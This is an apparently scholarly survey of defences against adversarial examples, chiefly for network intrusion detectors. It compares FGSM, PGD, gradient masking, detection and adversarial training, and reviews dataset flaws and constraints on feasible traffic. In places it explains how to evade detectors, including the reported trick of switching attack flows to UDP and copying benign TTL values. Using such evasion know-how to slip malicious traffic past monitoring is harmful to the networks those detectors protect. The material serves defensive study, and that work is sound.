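# Defences against adversarial examples: parameter protection, adversarial detection and robustness optimisation, in images, tabular data and network traffic

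## Adversarial examples and the systems they target

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true class stays the same. A photograph of a panda with faint noise added still shows a panda, but the classifier labels it "gibbon". A network attack whose packets the attacker has padded or delayed is still an attack, but the monitoring software lets it pass. Researchers were already probing the security of simple statistical classifiers in 2004, and Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that deep neural networks for images have the same weakness (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*). Most of the defences that followed came from research on images, and it is far from clear how much of that work applies to tables and network traffic, where columns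 depend on one another.

### How large a change counts

Let x be the original input, written as a list of numbers (pixel brightnesses, say, or the columns of a table), y its correct class and f the model. An adversarial example is an input x′ = x + δ for which

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The perturbation δ lists the change to each feature, and the budget ε caps the size of δ. The subscript p shows which measure of size is used. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, so a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker shift every feature by up to 0.1. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting a hundred features by 0.1 each gives an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 1, while shifting one feature by 0.5 gives 0.5 on both.

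An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it predict a particular class t, so that f(x′) = t. Neither changes the model itself. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem, called poisoning.

The perturbation budget is only a proxy for the requirement that the altered input still represents the same thing. It is a fairly good proxy for images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not change its answer over differences that small. The proxy is much weaker for traffic data, because valid records obey rules that a distance does not capture.

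### Finding the change

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower a loss L, a number that is large when the model's answer is wrong. To do this, backpropagation computes how L changes with each parameter. With the parameters fixed, it can also compute how L changes with each input feature, which gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. Each feature has one entry in this gradient, whose sign gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss and whose size gives how fast the loss rises.

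The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the signs:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The attack shifts every feature by the full ε in whichever direction increases the model's loss, and it needs only one pass of backpropagation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that in practice the attacker also clips the result to the valid range, such as 0 to 255 for a pixel.

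An example model with three features computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and classifies an input as "attack" when the score is positive and "benign" otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) scores 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the model correctly classifies it as "attack". The loss rises as the score falls, so FGSM lowers the features with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. With ε = 0.2, the input becomes (0.3, 0.8, 0.2). The score falls by 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.7 to −0.1, and the class changes to "benign". Random noise of the same size is much less likely to change the class, because of the eight ways to move the three features up or down by 0.2, only this one takes the score below zero.

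The drop in any linear score equals ε times the number of features times the average size of a weight. With 3,000 features of the same average weight, a step of 0.0002 per feature would cause the same drop. Goodfellow and colleagues thought adversarial examples arise mainly because networks are linear enough for many tiny changes to add up. An earlier guess had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Their experiments are consistent with the linear explanation. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25. FGSM raised the error of a logistic regression (a linear classifier) from 1.6% to 99% when distinguishing 3s from 7s. A maxout network, a type of neural network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read digits with changes of this size.

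A single FGSM step is the best possible L∞ attack on a linear score, but in a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can fail. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. At each step, it computes the gradient, moves each feature slightly in the FGSM direction, and brings any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. The attack is often run from several random starting points within the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a similar attack, the iterative gradient sign method, which gave better results than the single step. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from the same paper, uses numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

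An attacker without access to gradients can send the model many slightly different inputs and use its outputs to work out a useful direction in which to perturb an input (a query-only attack). The attacker can also train a second model to imitate the first and run FGSM or PGD on the imitation (a substitute-model attack).

### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and a claim of robustness means little without one. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. An attacker targeting an intrusion detector may have to infer even the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) describes an attacker who alters a few traffic features, sends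 the traffic and infers whether it got through from an acknowledgement or the lack of one.

Substitute models are useful because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model also fools another with a different architecture or different training data. Transfer is not reliable, however. In the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, an ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the examples computed from its own gradients, but only 40.9% of those computed on a second network trained to resist attack. Results for traffic classifiers also vary. Alatwi and Morisset report a substitute-model attack by Usama and colleagues on classifiers of traffic from the Tor anonymity network. The attack cut a neural network's accuracy from 96.3% to 2%, but it cut the accuracy of a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, only from 96.4% to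 63.95%.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. If a defender places a filter for suspicious inputs in front of a classifier, an adaptive attacker looks for a change to the input that gets past both. Testing with attacks that ignore the filter shows only whether it catches attackers who do not know about it. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, find that research on intrusion detection has only partly addressed adaptive attacks, and they urge researchers to test against them.

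Models are evaluated on clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs they classify correctly, and robust accuracy, the share they still classify correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. The logistic regression above has a clean accuracy of 98.4% and a robust accuracy of 1%. Because FGSM is exact for a linear model, that 1% is the true worst case for the budget. The maxout network's robust accuracy of 10.6% may not be its worst case, since a stronger attack such as PGD might lower it further. For a deep network, robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a high value can result from either a robust model or a weak attack.

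### Intrusion detection and flow features

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) monitors network traffic and flags attacks. Established commercial products match traffic against signatures, which are hand-written rules for known attacks, so they tend to miss attacks that have no rule. Most current research is on systems that learn from data, in the hope that they might generalise further, although Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, observes that commercial use of such systems is still rare.

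Most of the learned systems receive only a numerical summary of the packets. A packet is a small unit of data with a header (addresses, ports, protocol, control flags) and usually a payload, which is the content. Software such as CICFlowMeter groups packets that share the same pair of addresses, the same pair of ports and the same transport protocol within a time window, and summarises each group as one record, a network flow. If a client sends four packets of 60, 60, 500 and 60 bytes, the flow record holds a packet count of 4, a total of 680 bytes, a mean of 170 and a maximum of 500, along with the duration, the gaps between packets and similar figures for the server's replies.

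The summary omits the payload, which makes some attacks hard to detect. Flood gives the example of SQL injection, in which the attacker hides a database command inside what may be a single web request. The features in the summary also depend on each other, since changing the mean packet size of a real flow requires changing the total size, the packet count or both.

Detectors learn from such rows in two main ways. A supervised classifier trains on flows labelled "benign" or with the name of an attack, and learns a boundary between the classes. An outlier detector trains only on normal traffic. It estimates how probable each new flow would be in normal traffic and raises an alarm when the estimate falls below a threshold. This requires no examples of attacks and can in principle catch new ones, but it relies on attack traffic hardly overlapping with normal traffic. It also tends to produce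 more false alarms than signatures do, because plenty of unusual traffic is harmless.

The choice between a classifier and an outlier detector changes the attacker's task. An attacker can evade a classifier by crossing the decision boundary anywhere, even into a region where no real traffic lies, but must make the altered flow look like ordinary traffic to evade an outlier detector. In both cases the attacker usually cares about only one kind of error, an attack that passes as benign.

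### The datasets and their flaws

Real network traffic contains a lot of private information, so organisations seldom release it. Researchers instead script the behaviour of users and attackers on a test network and record the traffic. Work on defences often uses four datasets that were made this way or derived from one that was. All four have documented faults that affect how results can be interpreted.

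NSL-KDD is derived from traffic on a simulated air force base, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory released in 1999. Its makers removed redundant records and gave more weight to attack flows that 21 baseline algorithms had often misclassified. These changes made the benchmark harder but did not update the traffic. As Flood notes, nearly all the attacks are obsolete, with targets such as Windows NT, and much of the background traffic uses protocols that have since fallen out of use.

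UNSW-NB15, from 2015, contains traffic from a commercial tool for testing network equipment. Flood found that the protocol and time-to-live values separate benign from malicious flows with 98% accuracy, a flaw that directly affects adversarial work. Time-to-live is a counter in the packet header whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system, so it appears to reveal which machines took part in the simulation rather than how the attacks work.

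Flood then showed how this affects a published result. Sheatsley and colleagues had used UNSW-NB15 to test AJSMA, a white-box attack that respects rules on valid flows. Flood's alternative used no gradients. It changed every attack flow to UDP, one of the two common transport protocols, and copied the time-to-live values of benign traffic. This evaded every model in the test every time. AJSMA also succeeded every time against the network whose gradients it used, but its success rate fell to 79% on other neural networks and 16.6% on decision trees. The comparison is not exact, because Flood could not fully reproduce the original procedure. Still, if such a crude method evades every model, we cannot use success rates on UNSW-NB15 to distinguish good attacks from poor ones, and I see no reason to trust them more for evaluating defences.

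CIC-IDS2017 is larger, with over 2.8 million flows in 15 classes and about 80 features per flow. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the raw packets and the source code of CICFlowMeter. They found that the tool ended a flow at the first FIN packet. In TCP, the other common transport protocol, a FIN only announces that one side has finished sending. CICFlowMeter put the remaining packets, usually two, into a separate flow with the same label, and these fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset. The dataset's creators assigned labels by address and time, so a connection counts as an attack even if the attacker never sent any data. The DoS Hulk attack also failed, because the version used asked the web server to close connections that it was meant to hold open. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traces.

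Others have since produced their own corrections. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (Pekar and Jozsa, 2024), for example, offers two refined versions. These corrections improve the data, but they also mean that two papers reporting results on "CIC-IDS2017" may have used different flows or labels.

The successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, grew from roughly 14 machines to 500 and kept the fault in flow construction. Its attacks also fall within narrow stretches of time, so a model that sees the timestamp can guess the label from the time. Flood, working with Engelen, reran CADE, a method for spotting traffic unlike anything in the training data, with and without the timestamp. They measured its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and equals 1 at best. On the original data, removing the timestamp cut the score for the "Infiltration" attacks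 from 0.9999 to 0.0537. With corrected labels and flows, the score rose to 0.9964, still without the timestamp, so the method worked for that class. For password-guessing attacks on SSH, a remote login service, the score on the corrected data without timestamps was zero.

Repetition is probably a more common problem. The attack tools mostly ran with fixed settings against fixed targets, and some ran against closed ports, where the attacks could not work. Many attack flows are therefore near copies of one another, and a random split puts copies in both the training and test data. A clean accuracy of 99% may then reflect little more than memorisation. Flood reviewed 38 papers that rely on these and similar datasets. Almost all used flows with wrong or unclear labels, and none mentioned that some of the attacks had failed.

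## How defences are sorted into three groups

To evade a model, an attacker has to learn something about it, find a change to the input that alters the prediction, and get the system to accept the altered input. A defence can interrupt any of these three steps, so defences are usually sorted into three groups.

Parameter protection makes it harder for an attacker to learn about the model by hiding, distorting or varying the information an attack needs, above all the model's gradients. Robustness optimisation changes training so that the model classifies altered inputs correctly, which makes it harder for an attacker to find a change that works. Adversarial detection uses a detector to decide whether an input has been adversarially altered, and rejects or flags it if so.

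### One model with each defence

The earlier linear model labels a flow "attack" when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ is positive. With a budget of 0.2 per feature, FGSM changed the attack flow (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.8, 0.2), which scores −0.1, so the model labels it benign.

A defender who chooses parameter protection might round every feature to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. The score then changes in steps, so a tiny change to a feature usually has no effect on it. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. But rounding does not alter (0.3, 0.8, 0.2), which still scores −0.1, so an attacker who gets the right direction from a substitute model still evades the detector. Gradient masking of this kind makes the detector's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the errors they would lead to.

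In adversarial detection, the defender leaves the model unchanged and adds a check. Suppose that in genuine traffic x₂ is never more than twice x₁. The original flow satisfies this rule, since 0.6 is less than 1.0, but the altered flow breaks it, since 0.8 is more than 0.6. The model still labels the altered flow "benign", but the system raises an alarm. An attacker who knows the rule and keeps to it can only bring the score down to 0.1, for example with (0.3, 0.6, 0.2), so here the check works against an adaptive attack. If the rule were slightly looser and allowed x₂ to be up to three times x₁, the altered flow would pass.

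Robustness optimisation changes the model itself. If retraining shrinks the weight on x₂ from −1 to −0.5, the original flow scores 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the worst change within the budget lowers this by 0.2 × (2 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.6. The score stays at 0.3 or above, so no permitted change to this flow can evade the model. However, the new model may make mistakes that the old one did not. For example, a benign flow (0.2, 0.7, 0.2) that scored −0.2 before now scores 0.15, which is a false alarm.

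We can tell the groups apart by supposing that the attacker already has an adversarial example that fools the undefended model. Parameter protection fails, because it only makes such examples harder to find. A detector may still catch the input, although the classifier behind it still misclassifies it. A successfully retrained model classifies it correctly. A stricter test would also let the attacker search again with full knowledge of the defence, since a retrained model may have new weaknesses in place of the old ones.

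### Where the grouping and its labels come from

The division predates its use in intrusion detection. In 2019, Xu and colleagues sorted defences into gradient masking, robust optimisation and adversary detection in a review covering images, graphs and text. They gave gradient masking its own group because most attack algorithms rely on the classifier's gradients, so obscuring them disrupts the attack.

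Teaching material then adopted the scheme. University of Idaho's *Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* presents the same three groups and cites the review. A later lecture in the same department, *Defenses against Evasion Attacks* (2024), keeps the groups and adds subdivisions. It divides gradient masking into methods that make gradients explode or vanish, shatter (as in the rounding example) or become random. Under robust optimisation it lists adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples; regularisation, which adds a penalty during training to keep the model from reacting too strongly; and certified defences. It divides detection into separate detection models, statistical tests, and checks on whether a prediction stays consistent.

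The term "parameter protection" comes from research on network traffic. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2023) use the labels "parameter protection, robustness optimization, and adversarial detection" in *A Simple Framework to Enhance the Adversarial Robustness*, and they credit the division to a survey by He, Kim and Asghar (2023), *Adversarial Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. According to Yuan and colleagues, the core idea of parameter protection is to hide gradients by making them discrete, random, vanishing or exploding. The Idaho lecture divides gradient masking in nearly the same way, so "parameter protection" looks like a newer name for gradient masking.

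"Parameter protection" is not a very good name, because FGSM and PGD follow the gradient with respect to the input, and a white-box attacker has the parameters anyway. Its one advantage is that it is broad enough to include defences that don't change the model's gradients. For example, a defender might add noise to the confidence scores that a model returns, which deprives a query-only attacker of accurate information.

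Yuan and colleagues also used the grouping to choose a defence, and settled on detection. They rejected parameter protection because attackers can eventually get around it. They rejected adversarial training, the main form of robustness optimisation, because defenders may not be able to obtain the attack traffic to train on and because it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. A large network may carry thousands of flows per second, so even a slight loss of accuracy can cause hundreds of false alarms.

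This argument isn't enough to judge whole groups of defences. Detectors also flag innocent inputs, so the same volume of traffic is a problem for them too. How much of a problem depends on what the system does with a flagged flow. Yuan and colleagues send flagged flows to a second classifier instead of raising an alarm each time, which makes detection look better than it would on its own.

### Other things "parameter protection" could mean

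The phrase could equally describe two other kinds of security work, which deal with different attacks.

Some defences protect a model's stored weights from corruption. A hardware fault or an intruder can change the weights in a file or in memory. The owner can detect this with a checksum, a short value computed from the file that will almost certainly change if the contents do. Error-correcting memory can repair small faults. These measures don't help against adversarial examples, which work even when the weights are intact.

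The other is the prevention of model theft. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) describes a model stealing attack as one in which an attacker probes a black-box model and extracts enough information to build a close copy. Because an intrusion detector is expensive to develop, the theft is a loss to its owner even if nobody uses the copy to evade the original.

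Theft and evasion overlap. An attacker can use a stolen copy as the substitute model in an evasion attack, so limiting queries may hinder both. But evasion does not require a faithful copy, and elShehaby and Matrawy point out that an attacker can train a substitute on similar data without querying the target. A defence that prevents all theft could therefore still leave evasion quite easy.

Yuan and colleagues write that parameter protection is commonly used against model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct private information about its training data. Hiding the confidence scores or making them less precise may help against both inversion and query-only evasion. But inversion is an attack on privacy and requires no misclassification, which further complicates the grouping.

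### Other ways to divide the field

The simplest schemes sort defences into two groups, such as detection and robustness, or adversarial training and changes to the model's architecture. A defence that only hides information does not fit clearly into either of these schemes. Such defences need their own group because they can appear effective in tests without making the model more robust.

In the university lecture *Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Gong starts from a general philosophy of security and distinguishes prevention, detection and response. Robust classifiers count as prevention. For response, Gong tentatively suggests manual labelling and collecting more data. The three-group scheme has no equivalent of response, which is a gap for intrusion detection. An image service can refuse a suspicious photograph and ask for another, but a system that monitors a copy of the traffic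 still has to decide whether a suspicious flow endangers the computers it protects.

elShehaby and Matrawy, in a draft dated March 2026, sort defences by where they sit in relation to the model. Pre-processing happens before the model makes a prediction, and includes detection, random padding of inputs and the removal of features. Model hardening happens while the model is being built or trained, and includes both adversarial training and gradient masking. Post-processing comes after the model, and includes adding noise to its outputs.

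This scheme is useful for estimating how much delay and computation a defence adds. Pre-processing delays every flow, while adversarial training takes a lot of computation, mostly before the system goes into service. The scheme is less useful for judging whether a defence will work. It groups gradient masking with adversarial training, although gradient masking leaves the model's errors in place and adversarial training is meant to remove them. It also separates random padding from random outputs, although both make the model's behaviour harder for an attacker to predict.

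*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) instead groups defences by when they are applied: during training, during deployment, or at inference, when the model makes predictions. The timing determines who can apply a defence. A company that buys a finished intrusion detector usually cannot retrain it, so it has to choose among methods for the later stages.

O'Reilly's *Defending Against Adversarial Inputs* groups defences in the way that most closely matches the three steps of an attack. The defender can improve the model, remove the adversarial part of an input, or minimise what the attacker knows. Purification, which transforms an input to remove a possible perturbation before the model classifies it, therefore has its own class. Concealment does too, though the paper warns against relying on it.

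The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* divides defences into heuristic ones, which perform well against particular attacks but have no theoretical guarantee of accuracy, and "certificated" ones, which have such a guarantee. Robustness optimisation includes both kinds. Adversarial training is heuristic, so a stronger attack may lower its measured robust accuracy. Certified robustness rests on a proof that no change within a stated set alters the prediction.

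Of these schemes, the division by attack step is the most useful for predicting how a defence will fail. An attacker can get around parameter protection by finding another source of information, and around a detector by finding an input that evades it and is still misclassified. To defeat a retrained model, the attacker needs a stronger search or a kind of change that the training did not cover. The divisions by pipeline position and by life stage are better for judging what resources a defence needs and when it acts.

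### Cases that fit badly

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the outputs of a first one. It belongs with parameter protection because its main effect in practice is to make the gradients very small, and the Carlini-Wagner attack still finds adversarial examples for distilled networks. It resembles robustness optimisation in that it changes how the defender trains the model. elShehaby and Matrawy list it under post-processing, which is odd because it happens during training.

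Distillation also shows that a defence can change groups after publication. Its inventors may believe it makes a model robust until someone with a better attack finds that it only hides the gradients. The same can happen with adversarial training if the attack used in training is weak. It is therefore safer to classify a defence by its measured effect than by its design or intended effect.

Purification changes the input without rejecting it or retraining the model. For example, Guo and colleagues cropped images, rescaled them and reduced their colour depth. Yuan and colleagues class these operations as parameter protection because they block gradients or add randomness. They also note that Athalye and colleagues got around such defences by replacing the gradient-blocking step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

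Purification is hard to assign to one group because the same operation can remove a perturbation or merely mask gradients, depending on the attacker's budget and the input. Suppose a defence rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1. If a feature is exactly 0.5 and the attacker can shift it by at most 0.04, rounding restores the original value, even if the attacker knows about the defence. If the budget is 0.2, the attacker can move the feature to 0.3, and rounding only hides the gradient. A feature that starts at 0.54 has little protection even against small changes, because a shift of 0.02 is enough to make it round to 0.6 instead of 0.5. Purification is easiest to study alongside detection, because both act on the input before the system relies on a prediction, and because a large difference between the predictions before and after purification is a sign of tampering.

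Random noise at prediction time usually counts as parameter protection. elShehaby and Matrawy describe AdvGuard, a defence by Kwon and colleagues that adds noise to the confidence scores so that an attacker who can only query the model gets unreliable feedback. It does not protect against an attacker who uses a substitute model trained without queries. Its value for a NIDS is also doubtful, because outsiders do not normally see the scores.

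The defence in Ke He's University of Auckland thesis, *Adversarial Attacks, Defences and Visualisation for AI-based NIDS*, randomises the detector more deeply by changing its decision boundary, so an input designed for one boundary may fail against the next. In He's experiments, attackers could still make their traffic more evasive, but doing so made it significantly less malicious. This is more useful than a drop in evasion alone, because an attacker gains little from traffic that gets through but does no harm.

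Unlike the other noise-based methods, randomised smoothing belongs with robustness optimisation, because it does not depend on the attacker not knowing the defence. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, which can yield a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defender generates the noise.

An ensemble defence can belong to any of the three groups, or to more than one, because "ensemble" only means that the defender combines several things. Yuan and colleagues put ensemble adversarial training under robustness optimisation. In this method, introduced by Tramèr and colleagues, the defender trains the target model on adversarial examples generated using several existing models. Picking one of several models at random for each input is parameter protection, and raising an alarm when the models disagree is detection. elShehaby and Matrawy use "ensemble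 defences" for combinations of whole strategies. Their example is Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training, which detects adversarial examples and adds them to the data for further training, so it is both detection and robustness optimisation.

Gong's example is a digit classifier with the ten usual labels and an eleventh, "adversarial", for altered inputs. The lecture treats it as detection, which seems right even though the defender trains the model on adversarial examples, much as in adversarial training. A robust classifier should label an altered 3 as "3", while this model should label it "adversarial" without identifying the digit.

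The difference is smaller for an intrusion detector, because the operator gets an alarm whether the system labels a disguised attack "attack" or "adversarial". But it matters when the altered flow is harmless. Yuan and colleagues point out that an attacker can also alter benign traffic to cause so many false alarms that nobody trusts the system. They therefore treat "adversarial" and "malicious" as separate properties, and their second classifier decides whether a flagged flow is malicious. Their complete system combines a detector with a classifier they chose because adversarial examples transfer to it less readily, so only part of the system is detection.

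The groups therefore overlap, and they do not cover every defence. One defence that elShehaby and Matrawy describe selects features that are difficult or impossible for an attacker to alter in real traffic. It does not hide information about the model or flag adversarial inputs, and the training procedure can stay the same. Its effect is closest to that of robustness optimisation, because even an attacker who knows the whole system can make fewer harmful changes.

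Suspicious-query detection is also hard to classify. The defender looks for patterns across a series of queries that suggest someone is probing the model, though any single query may look ordinary. This is detection in the everyday sense, but its effect makes it parameter protection, because it interrupts attackers while they are still learning about the model.

Defenders may get some protection without intending it. Many systems need regular retraining because normal traffic changes. In experiments, elShehaby and Matrawy found that continuous retraining can weaken gradient-based attacks even when the new training data contains no adversarial examples. If the attacks fail because they rely on outdated gradients, retraining works as parameter protection, and an attacker who obtains the current model should regain the advantage. If the newer models are harder to fool even with their own gradients,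 retraining works as robustness optimisation. To tell which, a tester would have to craft new attacks against each new version.

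## What an attacker can change in a table or a network flow

An attacker can set each pixel of an image to any brightness from 0 to 255 without changing the others, and the result is still an image. An L∞ or L2 budget is based on this freedom and limits only how much the pixel values change. The columns of a table have different units and depend on one another, so a small change can produce a record that no real event could have generated, while a much larger change may produce a realistic one.

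### Where the image budget breaks down

The simplest problem is that features have different units. On raw flow features, a budget of 30 would let an attacker add 30 bytes to the mean packet size, 30 seconds to the duration and 30 packets to the count. Researchers usually rescale every column to run from 0 to 1, which makes the columns comparable but makes the size of the allowed change depend on the most extreme records. If the largest flow in the training set holds a billion bytes, a budget of 0.001 lets the attacker add a million bytes to a flow of 4,000 bytes.

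A neural network needs numbers as input, so categories such as "TCP" are often one-hot encoded: each category gets its own column, which holds 1 if the category applies and 0 if it does not. This turns the 41 features of NSL-KDD into 123 columns. With a budget of 0.2, FGSM can produce a record that is 0.8 TCP and 0.2 UDP, which matches no real protocol. A genuine switch from TCP to UDP changes two columns by 1 each. An L∞ budget below 1 therefore forbids every change of category, while a budget of 1 allows any change.

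Small perturbation budgets for images are also meant to keep people from noticing the changes. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, argue that this requirement is meaningless for data that people never look at. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, think people can easily spot a changed value in a table, so they score attacks on how inconspicuous the changes are as well as on how often they succeed. Which view is right depends on whether people read the data. A bank clerk may read a loan application line by line, but nobody reads thousands of flow records per second. To evade a NIDS, an attacker must follow the rules of network traffic, keep the attack working and pass any automatic checks the defender runs.

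### The rules of a valid record

A domain constraint is a rule that every valid input obeys. The simplest rules set the range and type of a single feature. A packet count is a whole number and never negative, and a port number is at most 65,535. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing detector with a yes/no feature for whether a web page uses the "mailto" function. If an attack sets this feature to 0.5, no web page can match the result. In each group of one-hot columns, exactly one column must be 1.

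A feature is immutable if the attacker cannot change it. Sheatsley and colleagues mention round-trip times, which depend on the network as a whole. Features that count other machines' recent connections are similar. Some features can change in only one direction. For instance, an attacker can pad a packet but cannot shrink it below the size of the content it has to carry.

Features can constrain one another. Some constraints are arithmetic, such as total bytes equalling packet count times mean packet size. Others are logical, such as only TCP flows having TCP flags. In NSL-KDD, Sheatsley and colleagues found 112 encoded features that can occur in a TCP flow, but only 27 for UDP and 29 for ICMP, a protocol for error and diagnostic messages. An attacker using TCP therefore has far more features to choose from.

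Finally, the altered traffic must still work as an attack. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, illustrate this with Slowloris, which ties up a web server by opening many connections and keeping them open for as long as possible. In their example, the gaps between packets vary from 20 to 30 seconds, and the server closes any connection that goes more than 30 seconds without a packet. An attacker could change the minimum and maximum gap to 22 and 28 seconds and still do harm. A minimum of 18 and a maximum of 32 are possible, but the server would close the connection before the late packet arrived. A minimum of 26 and a maximum of 24 are impossible because the minimum exceeds the maximum. All three versions might fool a classifier, but only the first is useful to the attacker.

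The feasible set of an input x contains the inputs that satisfy all of these rules:

F(x) = {x′ ∈ D : x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every j in I, and x′ preserves the function of x}.

Here D is the set of records with permitted ranges and types, valid one-hot groups and correct relations, and I is the set of immutable features. The attacker looks for an x′ in F(x) with f(x′) ≠ y and a cost c(x, x′) within a budget B. The image threat model is the special case in which D is the set of all images, I is empty, the cost is the Lp norm of the change, and B is small enough that we can assume the image's content is preserved.

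### One flow, changed three ways

Consider a malicious flow that lasts 2 seconds and contains 10 packets totalling 4,000 bytes. Its mean packet size is 400 bytes and its rate is 5 packets per second. Suppose the detector's gradient shows that a mean size of 430 bytes would make the flow look benign.

| Version | Duration (s) | Packets | Total bytes | Mean size | Packets per second | Consistent? |
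|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 10 | 4,000 | 400 | 5 | Yes |
| Mean raised alone | 2 | 10 | 4,000 | 430 | 5 | No |
| Every packet padded by 30 bytes | 2 | 10 | 4,300 | 430 | 5 | Yes |
| Two packets of 580 bytes added | 2 | 12 | 5,160 | 430 | 6 | Yes |

If a flow record lists ten packets and 4,000 bytes, raising only the mean packet size to 430 bytes makes the record impossible, because ten packets with that mean contain 4,300 bytes. An attacker can reach the same mean in real traffic by padding packets or adding extra ones, but the two methods change different features.

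A full flow record has many more columns than these five, and the others must change too. Padding raises the smallest and largest packet sizes by 30 bytes each. If the two extra packets fall within the same 2 seconds, the average gap between packets drops from 0.22 to 0.18 seconds. The attack also fails if the receiving program can't handle the extra bytes.

### Feature space and problem space

The table above lists feature vectors, which software computes from the packets an attacker sends. The feature space is the set of vectors a model can receive, and the problem space is the set of real objects, such as packets, that they are computed from. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) write this computation as a function φ that maps an object z to a feature vector x = φ(z). For images, φ does little more than read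 off the pixels, so anyone who has the altered vector also has the altered image. For software and network traffic, φ usually has no inverse.

A feature vector may correspond to no possible flow, like the record with ten packets, 4,000 bytes and a mean of 430, or to many different flows. The original flow, with ten packets and 4,000 bytes, might consist of ten packets of 400 bytes, or of two packets of 1,500 bytes and eight of 125. All five features are identical in both cases, but if the network carries packets of at most 1,500 bytes, an attacker can pad every packet in the first flow and only the eight smaller ones in the second, so the feature vector alone is not enough to determine which changes the attacker can make.

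Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define an attack as a sequence of edits T to the object itself, with four requirements. The attacker must be able to make the edits automatically, the edited object must keep its function and look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the edits must survive any processing before the object reaches the model. An attack that relies on unusual packet padding, for example, fails the last requirement if a firewall strips the padding before the packets reach the detector.

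Edits that meet these requirements seldom produce exactly the change that the gradient called for. The result is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η contains the side effects. In the flow above, δ is 30 bytes on the mean. Padding has a side effect of 300 total bytes. The two extra packets have side effects of 2 on the packet count, 1,160 on the total bytes and 1 on the rate. Side effects do not follow the gradient, so they can help the attacker or hurt. Suppose the detector's attack score falls by 0.01 for each byte of mean size, rises by 0.4 for each packet per second, and ignores everything else. Padding then lowers the score by 0.3. The extra packets also take off 0.3 through the mean but add 0.4 through the rate, so the flow ends up looking more like an attack than it did before.

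The paper proves that a real attack exists only if there is a successful attack in feature space that obeys the feature-space constraints. It also proves the converse, provided that for every permitted change to the features, the attacker has an edit that produces exactly that change. Images meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately. An attacker who alters network flows may meet it for a few features at most, and can then restrict the search to those features.

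A defender can rule out real attacks by proving that no feature-space attack exists, even if nobody knows how to turn feature vectors back into packets. But the constraints in the proof must allow everything that real traffic can do. If they are too strict, the proof doesn't cover some attacks that an attacker could carry out.

Pierazzi and colleagues built a working attack on Android malware detection that met these requirements. They copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones, and because they only added code, the malicious part kept working. In experiments on about 170,000 apps, the altered malware evaded both DREBIN, a linear classifier, and a version of it that other researchers had hardened against attack. Producing each altered app took a few minutes on average. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, which is a strong assumption.

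### What an attacker of a NIDS can know and reach

In practice, defenders keep an intrusion detector isolated, and Vitorino and colleagues think an attacker is highly unlikely to have full access to the model. The attacker has to infer the detector's outputs from whether the cyber-attack succeeds, and a failure is hard to interpret because the owner may have patched the target or the network may have lost a packet. Each failed attempt also risks alerting the defender. However, Vitorino and colleagues say that detectors are processing more and more traffic, which gives attackers more opportunities to probe them.

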